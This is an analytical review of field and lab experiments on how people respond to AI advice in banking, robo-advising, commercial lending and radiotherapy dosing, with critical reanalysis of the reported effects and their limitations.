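The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a plausible range from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. Giving bankers the final say therefore did not clearly reduce accuracy, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a modest loss.

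The bankers did not improve on the AI either. They had only the seven facts that the software already used, and had never met the borrowers. A banker who knew that an applicant's employer was about to close would have had a better reason to depart from the rating.

### What the label changed

For the second stage, research assistants approached customers in the same two branches in October and November 2021. The researchers dropped seven people who gave the same answer to everything, which left 130 customers. For each of ten loans, customers decided whether to invest €100 or keep it, once before receiving advice and once after.

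The researchers randomly assigned customers to be told that their adviser was an AI (45 customers), a banker who had worked with an AI (42) or a banker (43). Both banker groups received the same advice, which was the bankers' most common final answer for each loan, so the groups differed only in whether the researchers mentioned the AI.

The AI and the bankers gave different risk ratings or recommendations on six of the ten loans. The simplest comparison uses the other four, where customers received the same advice regardless of its label.

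| Decisions that matched the advice, four loans | Labelled AI | Labelled banker with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the customer saw the advice | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| After the customer saw the advice | 68.3% | 79.2% |

On these loans, customers who received AI advice ended up, on average, about where they had started, while those who believed a banker was involved moved about 14 points towards the advice. Some people in the AI group may have switched to the recommended choice while others switched away from it, so the unchanged average doesn't mean everyone ignored the software.

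A regression on all ten loans gave a similar result. After adjusting for the customer's first choice, the loan, the advice and several other factors, Yang and colleagues estimated that the banker-with-AI label raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. For loans that the adviser rated as riskier, the estimate was 21.3 points, and for the rest it was 9.4 points and not statistically significant. The gap between these two estimates is weak evidence that the label has a larger effect on risky loans, because by a rough calculation it is about 1.4 times its standard error.

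Customers followed the advice about equally whether they were told about a banker with an AI or a banker alone. They seem to have responded to the banker, because if they had valued the combination of human and machine, those told about both should have followed the advice more.

However, the descriptions differed in more than the adviser's identity. Customers with either banker label read that the bank manager's commission created no incentive to mislead them, while those with AI advice read nothing about incentives. Some of the 15.5 points may have come from this reassurance.

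### How much the customers gained

Yang and colleagues report that the banker-with-AI label raised customers' payoffs by 44.92% compared with the AI label. This large estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives total losses great weight. An increase from €0 to €100 adds 4.6 to the logarithm, compared with about 0.5 for an increase from €100 to €173.

If eight customers in 100 decisions keep their €100 instead of losing it, and nothing else changes, the average logarithm rises by 0.37, or a gain of about 45% under the same conversion. The average payoff rises by only €8, about 7% of the study's average final payoff of €111.

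Across all three groups, the average payoff fell slightly after advice, from €115 to €111. Customers who disliked risk may still have been better off, because advice that steers people away from defaults can also steer them away from high interest. The regression therefore supports the claim that the human label helped customers in this trial, but they did not earn 45% more money.

### Why a banker's involvement persuades

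In 2024, the researchers ran an online experiment with the same ten loans to find out why the label worked. They recruited 100 German speakers and kept 87 for the analysis. This time everyone received the bankers' advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a banker who had worked with an AI. The two descriptions were similar in length, and everyone was told that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The banker label raised agreement by 7.1 points, about half the effect estimated in the branches.

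Before learning the 70% figure, participants expected, on average, 76% accuracy from a banker with an AI, 69% from an AI and 65% from a banker alone. Adjusting for expectations about the AI and the banker-AI pair barely changed the effect of the label. In the branches, the banker alone had been about as persuasive as the banker with an AI, even though online participants expected a lone banker to be the least accurate.

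Yang and colleagues instead point to emotional trust, which they measured by asking whether people felt comfortable and content relying on the adviser. People who had been unsure of their first decisions reported more of this trust when a banker was involved, and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. The researchers estimated that emotional trust accounted for about 4 points of extra agreement among unsure participants, and they found no such effect among confident ones.

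This explanation is plausible but tentative. Of the five possible reasons the researchers tested, only emotional trust showed a significant link with uncertainty, and testing five makes a chance finding more likely than testing one. They also measured trust after people had made their final decisions, so following the advice may have led people to report feeling comfortable with the adviser.

### When the advice is wrong

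Yang and colleagues warn that if a banker's involvement reassures people without making the advice more accurate, it can also make bad advice more persuasive. Their simplest comparison can't test this, because the advice was correct on all four loans where everyone received the same advice.

The AI and the bankers were each right on seven of the ten loans. Both recommended investing in a €12,000 loan to a care worker who later defaulted, so a customer who followed either would have lost the whole €100.

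The effect could reverse if the advice were wrong more often than right. Suppose a human label makes people 15.5 points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the advice is right on 70 of every 100 loans, the label produces about 11 more right decisions and 5 more wrong ones, a net gain of 6. If the advice is right on only 40, the label produces a net loss of 3, and at 50 it makes no difference.

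A bank that sells hybrid advice could get customers to follow its recommendations by naming a banker who did little more than approve the software's output. Customers would see the same label whether the banker had spent an hour on the recommendation or ten seconds, so a rule requiring human involvement protects them only if someone also checks how often the human catches mistakes.

### Explaining a risk score

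Explaining the recommendation is another commonly proposed way to win trust. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues tested one kind of explanation on the website of the unnamed French robo-advisor. Clients opening a tax-efficient savings plan answered a questionnaire and received a risk score from 2 to 10. A score of 2 meant a portfolio with 15% in shares, 9 meant 80%, and 10 meant 100%.

The website randomly showed about half the users a bar chart next to their score. The chart showed how long the average user with that score planned to invest, how likely they were to withdraw money, how they felt about risk and how much they could afford to invest. It did not show how the client's own answers had led to the score, so a client with a score of 9 could not tell from it whether, say, a shorter investment horizon would have produced an 8.

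All clients could open a panel that compared the other risk levels and choose one of them instead. The researchers counted the recommendation as accepted only if the client confirmed the exact score recommended. Over 105 days, 3,856 users signed 4,645 contracts. Clients accepted the score in 55.26% of contracts with the explanatory chart and 54.63% without it (p = 0.666). If the contracts are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 3.5, so a large benefit from this chart is unlikely. The chart also did not change how far clients moved from the recommended score or how often they opened the panel.

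Everyone who signed had seen the recommendation, so the trial's override rate is much cleaner than the bankers' 30%. Clients overrode the score in 45% of contracts, and in 79% of those overrides they took more risk than recommended. Acceptance varied greatly with the score.

| Recommended score | Portfolio in shares | Contracts | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 6 | 15% to 50% | 1,069 | 85% |
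| 7 | 60% | 391 | 65% |
| 8 | 70% | 1,120 | 49% |
| 9 | 80% | 1,869 | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 196 | 82% |

Nearly three quarters of clients who rejected a score of 8 chose 10 instead. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that many had decided on an all-share portfolio before they saw any recommendation. If so, explaining the score was unlikely to change their minds. These overrides also look more like a preference for shares than distrust of an algorithm.

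It is unclear whether that preference was wise. The company classed 87% of users as novices in financial experience, so expertise is a doubtful explanation for the overrides. But the average user was 38, and someone of that age who won't need the money for decades may have good reason to hold only shares.

Phone users had about 37% higher odds of accepting the score than computer users, and first-time users had about 39% higher odds than returning ones. Devices were not randomly assigned, so the device may not have caused the difference between phone and computer users. People who planned to study their options may have been more likely to use a computer.

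The explanation seemed to matter in one subgroup. Among clients who chose a safer portfolio than recommended, computer users who saw the chart moved about 0.4 of a level further down than those who did not. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether people had used the platform before. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, and only 448 contracts involved a move to a safer portfolio, so this result deserves little weight.

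The trial also left out everyone who never signed a contract. If the explanation led some doubtful people to leave or stay, the remaining groups would not be strictly comparable. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the two groups signed similar numbers of contracts (2,291 with the explanation and 2,354 without). Other explanations might work better, especially one that let clients see and correct the answer behind a score they disliked.

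### Lenders who adjust a credit model

The German bankers had no information about the borrowers that the AI didn't have. Commercial lenders often do have extra information, and *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a US field experiment that tested what happens when they can add it to a credit model. The experiment studied 428 suppliers that deliver goods and let their customers pay later. It concerns lending rather than financial planning, but it shows what professionals do when they can override a model.

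The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time. The service turned each prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. In November 2018, about half the suppliers received an on-screen slider, initially set to the recommended amount, with instructions to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The rest saw only the recommendation.

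Credit2B did not record how suppliers moved the slider, so the researchers compared the recommended credit lines with the amounts lent. The increase in deviation was 18% larger among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Total lending did not change detectably. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted some credit from the safest customers towards riskier ones.

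Overall, the suppliers with the slider later did better on payments and credit scores. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, a discussion of the published version, also notes larger declines in late payment and bigger sales orders. But the improvement in credit risk came only from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence, about which the public knew very little. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

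This pattern fits the idea that discretion helps when a person has information the model lacks. For example, a supplier who visits a customer's warehouse every week may notice that orders are growing. For a well-documented company, Credit2B probably already has most of the useful information.

When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse credit risk than the control group but a larger increase in sales orders. The model was trained to predict late payment, but suppliers also want to sell goods. Extending credit to a risky customer may be profitable even if the customer pays late, and judging overrides only by late payment misses this possible benefit.

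The trial compared more discretion with less, not humans with a fully automatic system, because suppliers in the control group could also depart from the recommendations. Across all suppliers and months in the data, the amount lent differed from the recommended line by an average of 62%. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Costello, sat on the vendor's advisory board.

Other lending studies show that human judgement can also make decisions worse. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. They made their decisions without the algorithm, whereas Costello's suppliers started from a machine's recommendation.

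*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used records from a small-business lender rather than a randomised trial. It found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations than when they accepted them automatically.

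### Small stakes, few sites and short follow-up

Because these trials assigned participants at random, it is reasonable to attribute differences between the groups to the label, the explanation or the slider, together with anything else that changed with it. But the setting may not be typical. The German customers came from two branches in neighbouring towns and spent about 17 minutes on the task. The researchers promised at least a 10% chance that one of a customer's twenty decisions would count for real money. At that minimum, losing €100 on a single loan cost the customer an expected 50 cents. A reassuring label might matter less to someone investing €50,000, who has more reason to examine the advice, or it might matter more, because a larger decision causes more anxiety.

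The French clients were making real choices about their savings, so low stakes are less of a concern. But the trial covered only sign-up for one product at one company. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues did not observe whether clients later paid money into the account, kept their chosen portfolio or earned a good return. An explanation that has no effect at sign-up could still help a client stay invested in a falling market, and this trial would not have detected that.

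Costello and colleagues had far more lending relationships and could observe real payments. Their data ended in February 2019, three months after the slider appeared. Three months is long enough to see whether a customer pays a short-term bill late, but too short to see how a riskier set of customers would fare in a recession.

The German trial also gave its savings-bank customers little experience of bad advice, because they made all their final decisions before learning which of the ten borrowers had defaulted. Earlier experiments suggest that people change how much they rely on an adviser after seeing its results, but this trial could not test whether a loss would change how customers responded to the banker's name.

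## Account records of robo-advisor clients

The trials with retail clients ended within minutes or at sign-up. Account records can show how clients invest their own savings over years of rising and falling markets. But these clients chose to use a robo-advisor, and people who do so may differ from others in ways that also affect their returns.

### What the records show and hide

A service's records usually give the dates each client joined and left, trades, monthly holdings, deposits and withdrawals. Some also log website visits and calls with an adviser. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, had most of these records for one US service, along with exit interviews for more than 95% of the clients who left.

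Account records mostly don't include the reasons for an entry. A client may withdraw money out of panic or to pay for a new roof. Records from one firm also leave out accounts elsewhere, so a client who looks reckless because their account is all in shares may keep two years' salary at a bank.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. Suppose people who join a robo-advisor already paid attention to their savings and would have earned 5% a year without it, while people who don't join earn 3%. If the joiners now earn 5.5%, the gap between the two groups is 2.5 percentage points, but the software added only half a point of that.

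Comparing clients' returns before and after they join a robo-advisor accounts for traits that stay constant, such as education, but not for other things that changed when they joined. Someone who has just decided to take saving seriously might sign up and move money out of cash in the same month, and would have moved the money anyway. Researchers get a more reliable answer when something unrelated to a client's finances, such as an adviser's calendar, determines which service the client receives.

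### Advisers matched by calendar

Greig and colleagues used a calendar in this way to study about 55,000 clients of a hybrid service between 2014 and 2018. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identified the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. Greig works for Vanguard. On average, the clients were 64 years old and had $758,378 in the service, so they were older and wealthier than the investors in most studies of trading.

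Software chose and managed the portfolios. A human adviser explained the plan, completed the sign-up, stayed in touch afterwards and helped with matters such as tax and debt. Advisers had almost no influence on the investments. Once the researchers accounted for a client's age or share of equities, the adviser's identity did not help explain the client's returns.

When new clients booked a first call, the system assigned them an adviser who was free at that time and had room for more clients, without considering how good the adviser was at keeping clients. Clients with more than $500,000 had a dedicated adviser, according to *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi, 2023), a set of slides on the earlier version.

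For each client, the researchers rated the adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed. If they had counted the client too, a departure would have lowered the adviser's rating, and the rating would then have seemed to predict the departure. They split advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups. After three years, 90.6% of clients matched with high-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of those matched with low-retention advisers.

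The matching of clients to advisers was close to random. Low-retention advisers' clients were about a year older than those of high-retention advisers, and more of them were men (61.8% versus 57.7%). With nearly 50,000 clients, a four-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But adjusting for these and other characteristics barely changed the result, so those characteristics probably don't explain why some advisers lost more clients.

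The matching solves only part of the self-selection problem. It makes the clients of different advisers comparable, but they had all chosen a service that came with a human adviser, and people who strongly dislike automated investing probably never joined. The study can show that some advisers keep more clients than others, but not how many clients would have left if they had dealt only with software.

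### Who leaves after a loss

The gap between the two groups of advisers widened when clients lost money.

| Share of clients leaving per month | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a month with a gain | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| After a month with a loss | 0.58% | 0.35% |
| Average return since joining is positive | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Average return since joining is negative | 0.62% | 0.43% |

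After a losing month, low-retention advisers lost about 14 more clients in every 10,000 than after a winning one, while high-retention advisers lost about one more. Clients who had lost money on average since joining were more likely to leave, whichever kind of adviser they had. High-retention advisers seem to help clients ignore one bad month, but to help less after a longer run of disappointing returns.

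Even with a low-retention adviser, more than 99% of clients stayed in the month after a loss. Few clients therefore behaved like the laboratory subjects who abandoned algorithms after seeing them err. However, the study period included no market fall on the scale of 2008 or March 2020, so these figures are not evidence of how clients would behave in a crash.

Greig and colleagues compared advisers with high and low client retention. High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others, and the extra time came from meetings the advisers scheduled themselves. Low-retention advisers had more contact with clients when markets were bad, and their clients spent longer on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401. The researchers conclude that reassurance works better before a loss than after it. This is plausible, but nobody randomly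 assigned the meetings, and advisers who schedule more meetings may also be better at explaining things.

In the exit interviews, 29% of clients who left said they wanted to manage their own money, and 6% said they disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of low-retention advisers were more likely to give these reasons, while clients of high-retention advisers were more likely to complain about costs and performance. Those who left low-retention advisers were also 50% more likely to keep investing on their own with the same company, which suggests that many of them rejected the advice service rather than the firm.

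The cost of leaving is unclear for these clients. In their model, Greig and colleagues set the advantage of staying at 0.21% a month, the average difference between the returns of advised and self-directed investors. That is about 2.5% a year, or $19,000 on an average account. But self-selection also affects this comparison, and some of the self-directed investors held only cash while the market rose. A client who left and kept the same index funds would have lost much less and saved an annual fee of about 0.3%.

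### Discomfort, pessimism and uncertainty

The 2023 version divided algorithm aversion into three parts. Clients may feel lasting discomfort with software managing their money, however well it performs. They may be pessimistic and expect lower returns than the software will deliver. Or they may be uncertain, with a reasonable estimate of the returns but little confidence in it. Experience should reduce pessimism and uncertainty but not discomfort. This meaning of algorithm aversion is looser than usual because the study had no human-managed portfolio for comparison.

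Greig and colleagues first estimated these parts directly from the rates at which clients left. In good markets, clients of high-retention advisers were 23% less likely to leave than clients of low-retention advisers, which could reflect less discomfort or less pessimism. Bad markets raised the annual rate of leaving by 1.63 percentage points among clients of low-retention advisers and by 0.16 points, or 90% less, among clients of high-retention ones. The researchers interpreted this difference as a reduction in uncertainty, since people who are unsure about a service should react more to each new result.

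Data on experienced clients help separate discomfort with the software from pessimism about it, because these clients should already know what it can do. High-retention advisers still reduced leaving by 21% in this group, which suggests that discomfort mattered more than pessimism.

The 2025 version replaced these calculations with a full model of a client who decides each month whether to stay. The client considers the extra return expected from the service, any benefit or discomfort from being in it, and the chance that future returns will bring better news. After each month, the client revises the expected extra return:

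new estimate = old estimate + (actual extra return − old estimate) / (n + 1)

Here n is the client's confidence, measured in months of past returns, and it rises by one each month. A client with a high n hardly reacts to one more result, as if they had already seen many.

Greig and colleagues chose the model values that best reproduced how many clients stayed during the first 15 months after good and bad returns. New clients of low-retention advisers behaved as if they had already seen about 12 years of returns (140 months), and those of high-retention advisers as if they had seen about 20 years (235 months). If the first month's return is 4 percentage points below expectations, clients of low-retention advisers, who are less confident in their estimate of the monthly return, lower it by 0.028 percentage points, while clients of high-retention advisers lower theirs by 0.017 points.

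| Part of aversion | What a high-retention adviser changed, 2023 estimate | What a high-retention adviser changed, 2025 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discomfort | 21% less leaving among experienced clients | A benefit worth an extra 0.3% of the portfolio a year |
| Pessimism | Less important than discomfort | Not estimated |
| Uncertainty | 90% less reaction to bad markets | Initial confidence worth 20 years of returns instead of 12 |

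The later version does not estimate pessimism because it assumes every client starts with the correct average expectation. If clients were pessimistic, the model would attribute some of the resulting departures to discomfort or uncertainty.

The later estimates also don't show discomfort in the ordinary sense, because both groups of clients valued being in the service apart from its returns. That value was equivalent to 4.8% of the portfolio a year for clients with a low-retention adviser and 5.1% for those with a high-retention one. Greig and colleagues suggest that clients valued services such as tax planning, or expected better returns than past performance justified. But several per cent a year is a lot to pay for tax planning and two hours of conversation, so I read these figures mainly as a result of fitting the model to data in which so few people left.

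In the model, moving a client from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth as much to the client as a one-time payment of 9.6% of their initial wealth. The extra confidence alone would be worth 0.4%, and the extra benefit from being in the service would be worth 8.9%. The firm also gains, because clients who stay keep paying fees. This gain is 0.16% of the assets in the paper's results table but 0.26% in its introduction.

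The evidence that clients learn from experience has become weaker. If uncertainty drove clients to leave, those who had been in the service longer should have reacted less to a bad market. In the 2023 results, a bad market raised the monthly leaving rate among clients of low-retention advisers by 0.219 percentage points for newer clients and only 0.044 points for long-standing ones. In the revised analysis, the increases were 0.157 and 0.139 points, which are hardly different.

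### Savers who keep the final say

Vanguard's clients handed over their portfolios and could then stay or leave. The French savings service described earlier leaves each decision with the employee, so its records show more about how people respond to individual pieces of advice. Bianchi and Brière found that subscribers paid more attention to their savings after joining and traded more. After the software's email alerts, they rebalanced differently and stayed closer to their target portfolios. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots help us make better choices?* reports that subscribers also spent more time on the plan's website.

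In *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) examined which savers changed most. They followed accounts from January 2016 to June 2021 and compared subscribers with "robo-curious" employees, who had begun to sign up then declined. The data came from Amundi, the asset manager where Brière works, and the researchers declare no material interest.

The software based its recommendations on how long the employee planned to invest and on a risk score that combined stated risk tolerance with financial knowledge. Employees who had no money in equities before joining raised their equity allocation by 13.5 percentage points afterward, while those who had 22.5% in equities raised it by 1.3 points. The next table gives the changes for other groups.

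| Subscriber | Change in share of equities (points) | Change in annual return after fees (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man | +5.4 | +2.86 |
| Woman | +2.4 | +1.97 |
| Aged 36 | +7.9 | +3.31 |
| Aged 54 | +0.7 | +2.08 |
| €845 in the plan | +6.8 | +3.45 |
| €16,800 in the plan | +2.6 | +2.03 |

The software did not use gender, but it recommended that women hold less in shares than men because women reported a lower tolerance for risk. Before it was introduced, men and women had held similar amounts in shares. Bianchi and Brière note that women tend to be less confident answering questions about finance, which may lower their scores. If so, a woman who followed the recommendation exactly may have ended up with less risk than suited her. But the records can't show which women had understated their tolerance.

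Women were also somewhat less likely than men to subscribe, particularly when the software proposed more shares. In the paper's regression, the gap was about 2 percentage points when the software did not propose more shares and 4.5 points when it did. The paper's text describes women as "twice less likely" to accept in the second case, which overstates the result, since only the gap roughly doubled.

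### How much of the gain came from the software

Bianchi and Brière address self-selection by comparing each account with its own past and adjusting for market movements that affected everyone in a given month. Comparing subscribers with the robo-curious also helps, because both groups had shown an interest, though the robo-curious chose not to subscribe. The software would still look more effective than it was if some people subscribed because they had already decided to take more risk.

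The results for equities are still fairly convincing. Nearly all of the change came in the month people subscribed, when the software carried out the allocation they had just accepted. Some might have bought shares anyway, but probably not in the same month and in amounts so close to the recommendation.

The results for returns are harder to accept at face value. Subscribers aged 54 moved only 0.7 percentage points more of their money into shares, yet their returns rose by 2.08 points a year. Bianchi and Brière attribute about a third of that increase to better rebalancing after joining, which leaves 1.4 points for the portfolio change at sign-up. Even if shares had beaten the other funds by 20 points a year, shifting 0.7% of the money into them would have added only 0.14 points. Better funds within each category might explain some of the rest, but so might differences between people who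 joined and people who didn't.

To separate the effect of rebalancing from that of the initial change, the researchers used 1,295 robo-curious employees whose equity share was already within 5 points of the recommendation. The software would have changed little for them at sign-up, so any later difference between them and subscribers should come mostly from rebalancing. By this estimate, rebalancing accounted for 60% of the gain among savers with small portfolios and 28% among those with large ones. The comparison is sensible, but it relies on people who had turned the service down.

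Subscribers whose earlier returns were 0.2% a year gained 5.95 percentage points, while those who had earned 8.7% gained 1.17 points. Bianchi and Brière conclude that the software made returns more equal. However, luck probably explains part of this result, because people with unusually poor returns in one period tend to do better in the next, with or without advice. The main regression does not adjust for this.

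The estimated effects on inequality also depend on how the researchers built their sample. They included all the subscribers but only 20,000 of the roughly 175,000 employees who had begun to sign up and then declined. As a result, about 40% of people in the sample had subscribed, compared with about 8% of everyone who began signing up. The published estimates match the 40% rate. For example, 45% of savers with small portfolios in the sample subscribed and gained 3.45 points, while 35% of those with large portfolios subscribed and gained 2.03. Multiplying each group's subscription rate by its gain gives a difference of 0.84 points between the groups. A rough calculation that includes the missing decliners gives much smaller changes.

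| Gap in annual returns | Published change | Change with decliners restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men ahead of women | Widens by 0.48 points | Widens by 0.09 points |
| Older ahead of younger | Narrows by 0.55 points (74%) | Narrows by 0.10 points (14%) |
| Large portfolios ahead of small | Narrows by 0.84 points (37%) | Narrows by 0.18 points (8%) |

Across all the employees who were offered the service, the changes would be smaller still, because most never began to sign up.

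### Poorly and well diversified portfolios

The French savers chose between funds, which already spread money over many companies. Investors who pick individual shares have more to gain from diversification, but the benefit of each additional share shrinks quickly. If shares moved independently and each had a standard deviation of 40%, an equal mix of four would have a standard deviation of 20%, and a mix of 16 would have one of 10%. Adding four more shares to the 16 would reduce it only to 8.9%. Real shares tend to move together, so the reductions are smaller, but they still shrink as more shares are added.

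In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a portfolio tool at an Indian broker whose clients bought individual shares. The tool proposed a new mix, and the client decided whether to place the trades. Clients who had held shares in only a few companies went on to hold shares in more, with lower volatility and better returns. Clients who were already well diversified went on to hold shares in slightly fewer companies, and their portfolios became somewhat less volatile, but they also traded more. Both groups became less prone to biases such as selling winners too early.

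To reduce self-selection, D'Acunto and colleagues used the broker's telephone campaign promoting the tool. They compared clients the staff reached with clients the staff called but could not reach. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, because whether someone answers a call is partly chance. But people who answer their broker's calls may be more interested in their investments, and those who then agree to try the tool have still made a choice.

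Greig and colleagues' figures show similar room for improvement at Vanguard. In the month before joining, clients with dedicated advisers held about 23% of their money in cash, and index funds made up 44% of their fund holdings. A year after joining, clients across the service held 2% in cash, and index funds made up 83% of their fund holdings. Average fund expenses fell from about 0.21% to 0.09% a year. The two groups were not identical, but the software controlled the portfolios, so most of this change must have come from it.

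On a $500,000 account, the lower fund expenses would save about $600 a year, while an advice fee of 0.3% would cost $1,500. To break even, the client would need to gain about $900 a year from better diversification, less idle cash or help with planning. A client who already held a few cheap index funds and little cash would have the least to gain.

Rossi and Utkus (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the same service. The clients who gained most had little investment experience, held a lot of cash or owned expensive actively managed funds. Rossi and Utkus used machine learning to find which earlier characteristics predicted a larger gain. This method can identify which clients benefited most, but it does not remove self-selection. An inexperienced investor who signs up may be more willing to accept help than one who stays away, so the same gains might not follow if an employer enrolled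 everybody.

### Overrides and changes of risk level

The override rates in these studies cannot be compared across services. Vanguard's clients did not approve each trade, so the clearest way to reject the software's management was to leave, but many left for other reasons. A frightened client who stayed but asked for a safer portfolio would count as retained. In the French savings service, the 92% who began to sign up but did not subscribe cannot all be counted as overrides, because some may have stopped before they saw a recommendation and others may have disliked the fee.

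The 45% override rate in Boulu-Reshef and colleagues' trial is a cleaner measure, but it covers only the first choice of portfolio. To produce a comparable rate for later decisions, a service would have to record which alerts clients opened, which trades they then declined and how often they changed their risk level. To learn what those decisions cost in a falling market, researchers would also need to follow the portfolios of clients who left the service.

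## Experiments with clinicians on past or invented cases

In an experiment, researchers can ask clinicians for a decision, show them a recommendation and then ask again. The first answer shows what the clinician would have done without the advice, which investors' account records seldom do. To avoid putting anyone at risk, researchers use invented patients or the records of patients whose treatment is over. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) describe such an experiment, in which clinicians from two US cancer centres adjusted radiotherapy doses for past patients with lung or liver cancer.

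### Adjusting a dose partway through treatment

Hospitals usually give radiotherapy in separate sessions, called fractions, and measure the dose in grays (Gy). The standard lung treatment in this study was 30 fractions of 2 Gy. About two thirds of the way through, new scans can show how the tumour is responding, and a clinician can raise or lower the dose for the remaining fractions. A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour but also to damage healthy organs. For the last 10 fractions, clinicians could choose a dose from 1.5 to 4 Gy per fraction. The liver patients had three larger fractions, a month's break and then up to two more. Their standard dose was 10 Gy per fraction, and clinicians could choose from 1 to 15 Gy.

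The treatment recommender, ARCliDS, uses 13 facts about each patient, including measurements from scans and the levels of certain proteins in the blood. For every possible dose it predicts a tumour control probability (TCP), the chance that the treated tumour stays under control, and a normal tissue complication probability (NTCP), the chance of damage to healthy tissue. The basic score for a dose is

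TCP × (1 − NTCP)

For lung cancer, the software adds 2 points if TCP is above 70% and NTCP is below 17.2%, or 1 point if TCP is above 50% and NTCP is below 50%. Suppose one dose has a TCP of 72% and an NTCP of 15%, and a higher dose has 80% and 20%. Their basic scores are 0.61 and 0.64, but the bonuses raise them to 2.61 and 1.64, so the software ranks the lower dose first. A clinician could reasonably disagree if they think a gain of 8 percentage points in tumour control justifies 5 percentage points of extra risk.

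Clinicians saw these predictions on a graph of TCP against NTCP. The graph showed the possible doses in colors from yellow (lowest) to red (highest), with a green diamond for the recommended dose and bars for the uncertainty. Clinicians could therefore ignore the recommendation and use the graph to find a dose they preferred, and their comments suggest that some did.

The model's predictions were fairly rough. Given one lung patient whose tumour stayed under control and one whose tumour did not, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time. Its NTCP for lung patients covered only pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs, but the clinicians' written comments were mostly about damage to organs such as the oesophagus. Clinicians could therefore have good reason to reject a dose that looked safe on the graph.

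### How often clinicians changed the dose

Thirteen clinicians took part, and four completed both the lung and the liver evaluation, for a total of 17 evaluations. For each patient, they entered a dose and rated their confidence in it. On the next page, they saw the recommendation and again entered a dose and a confidence rating. They could not go back, and the second page did not show their first dose.

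| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 72 (9 clinicians, 8 patients) | 72 (8 clinicians, 9 patients) |
| Doses changed after the advice | 41 (57%) | 34 (47%) |
| Range between clinicians | 0% to 100% | 22% to 67% |
| Changes that raised the dose | 76% | 26% |
| Correlation of the change with the gap between the first dose and the AI's | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of trust with closeness to the AI's dose | 0.59 | 0.70 |
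| Correlation of confidence with closeness to the standard dose, before advice | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| The same correlation after advice | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.48 |

The US National Cancer Institute, which partly funded the study, reports in its summary *Will Experts Use Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Making Cancer Treatment Decisions?* that clinicians were more likely to adjust their decisions for lung cancer than for liver cancer. But the difference is only seven decisions out of 72, which could easily be chance.

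Two of the 17 evaluations, both of lung patients, contained no changes, and the other 15 contained at least two each. One of the clinicians who made no changes commented that "multiple level 1 trials" had shown no benefit from raising the dose. When judging a liver patient, the same clinician cut the dose from 7 to 4 Gy after ARCliDS recommended 4.2. That is a weight on advice of (4 − 7) / (4.2 − 7) = 1.07, slightly more than full adoption. This clinician evidently objected to raising lung doses rather than to taking advice from software.

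The other clinician gave ARCliDS the maximum trust score for all eight lung patients but kept every dose they had originally chosen. Those doses may already have been close to the recommended ones.

The correlation with trust is weaker evidence than it looks. Niraula and colleagues calculated trust from four questions worth five points in total, two of them for agreeing with the recommended dose. Clinicians who agreed with that dose automatically scored higher on trust, and they also had a reason to choose a similar dose.

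Clinicians were more confident when their dose was near the standard one, although this was clear only for liver cancer. In the lung group, the correlation was significant only after the advice and only when the researchers left out the two clinicians who had changed nothing.

### Asking the same question twice

Some clinicians would probably have changed their doses even without a recommendation. They had to enter a number from memory or work it out again, and any difference from the first number counted as a change. Niraula and colleagues did not include a group that answered twice without advice, so the 57% and 47% are not estimates of how many doses the software changed.

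Random variation can also look like a response to the software. Suppose a clinician hesitates between 2.0 and 2.4 Gy and ARCliDS recommends 2.2. Switching from either dose to the other would count as a change in the direction of the recommendation, even if the clinician had ignored it.

The same problem affects the correlation between the size of the change and the gap between the first dose and the AI's. Suppose clinicians ignore the software, and their answers vary randomly around their usual dose with variance s². Write v for the variance, across cases, of the gap between their usual dose and the AI's. The expected correlation is

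s / √(2(s² + v))

If v equals s², this is 0.5, close to the reported 0.53 and 0.60. If clinicians repeat their first answer half the time, which is nearer to what happened, it falls to 0.35. The advice probably influenced the doses, but the correlations likely overstate how much.

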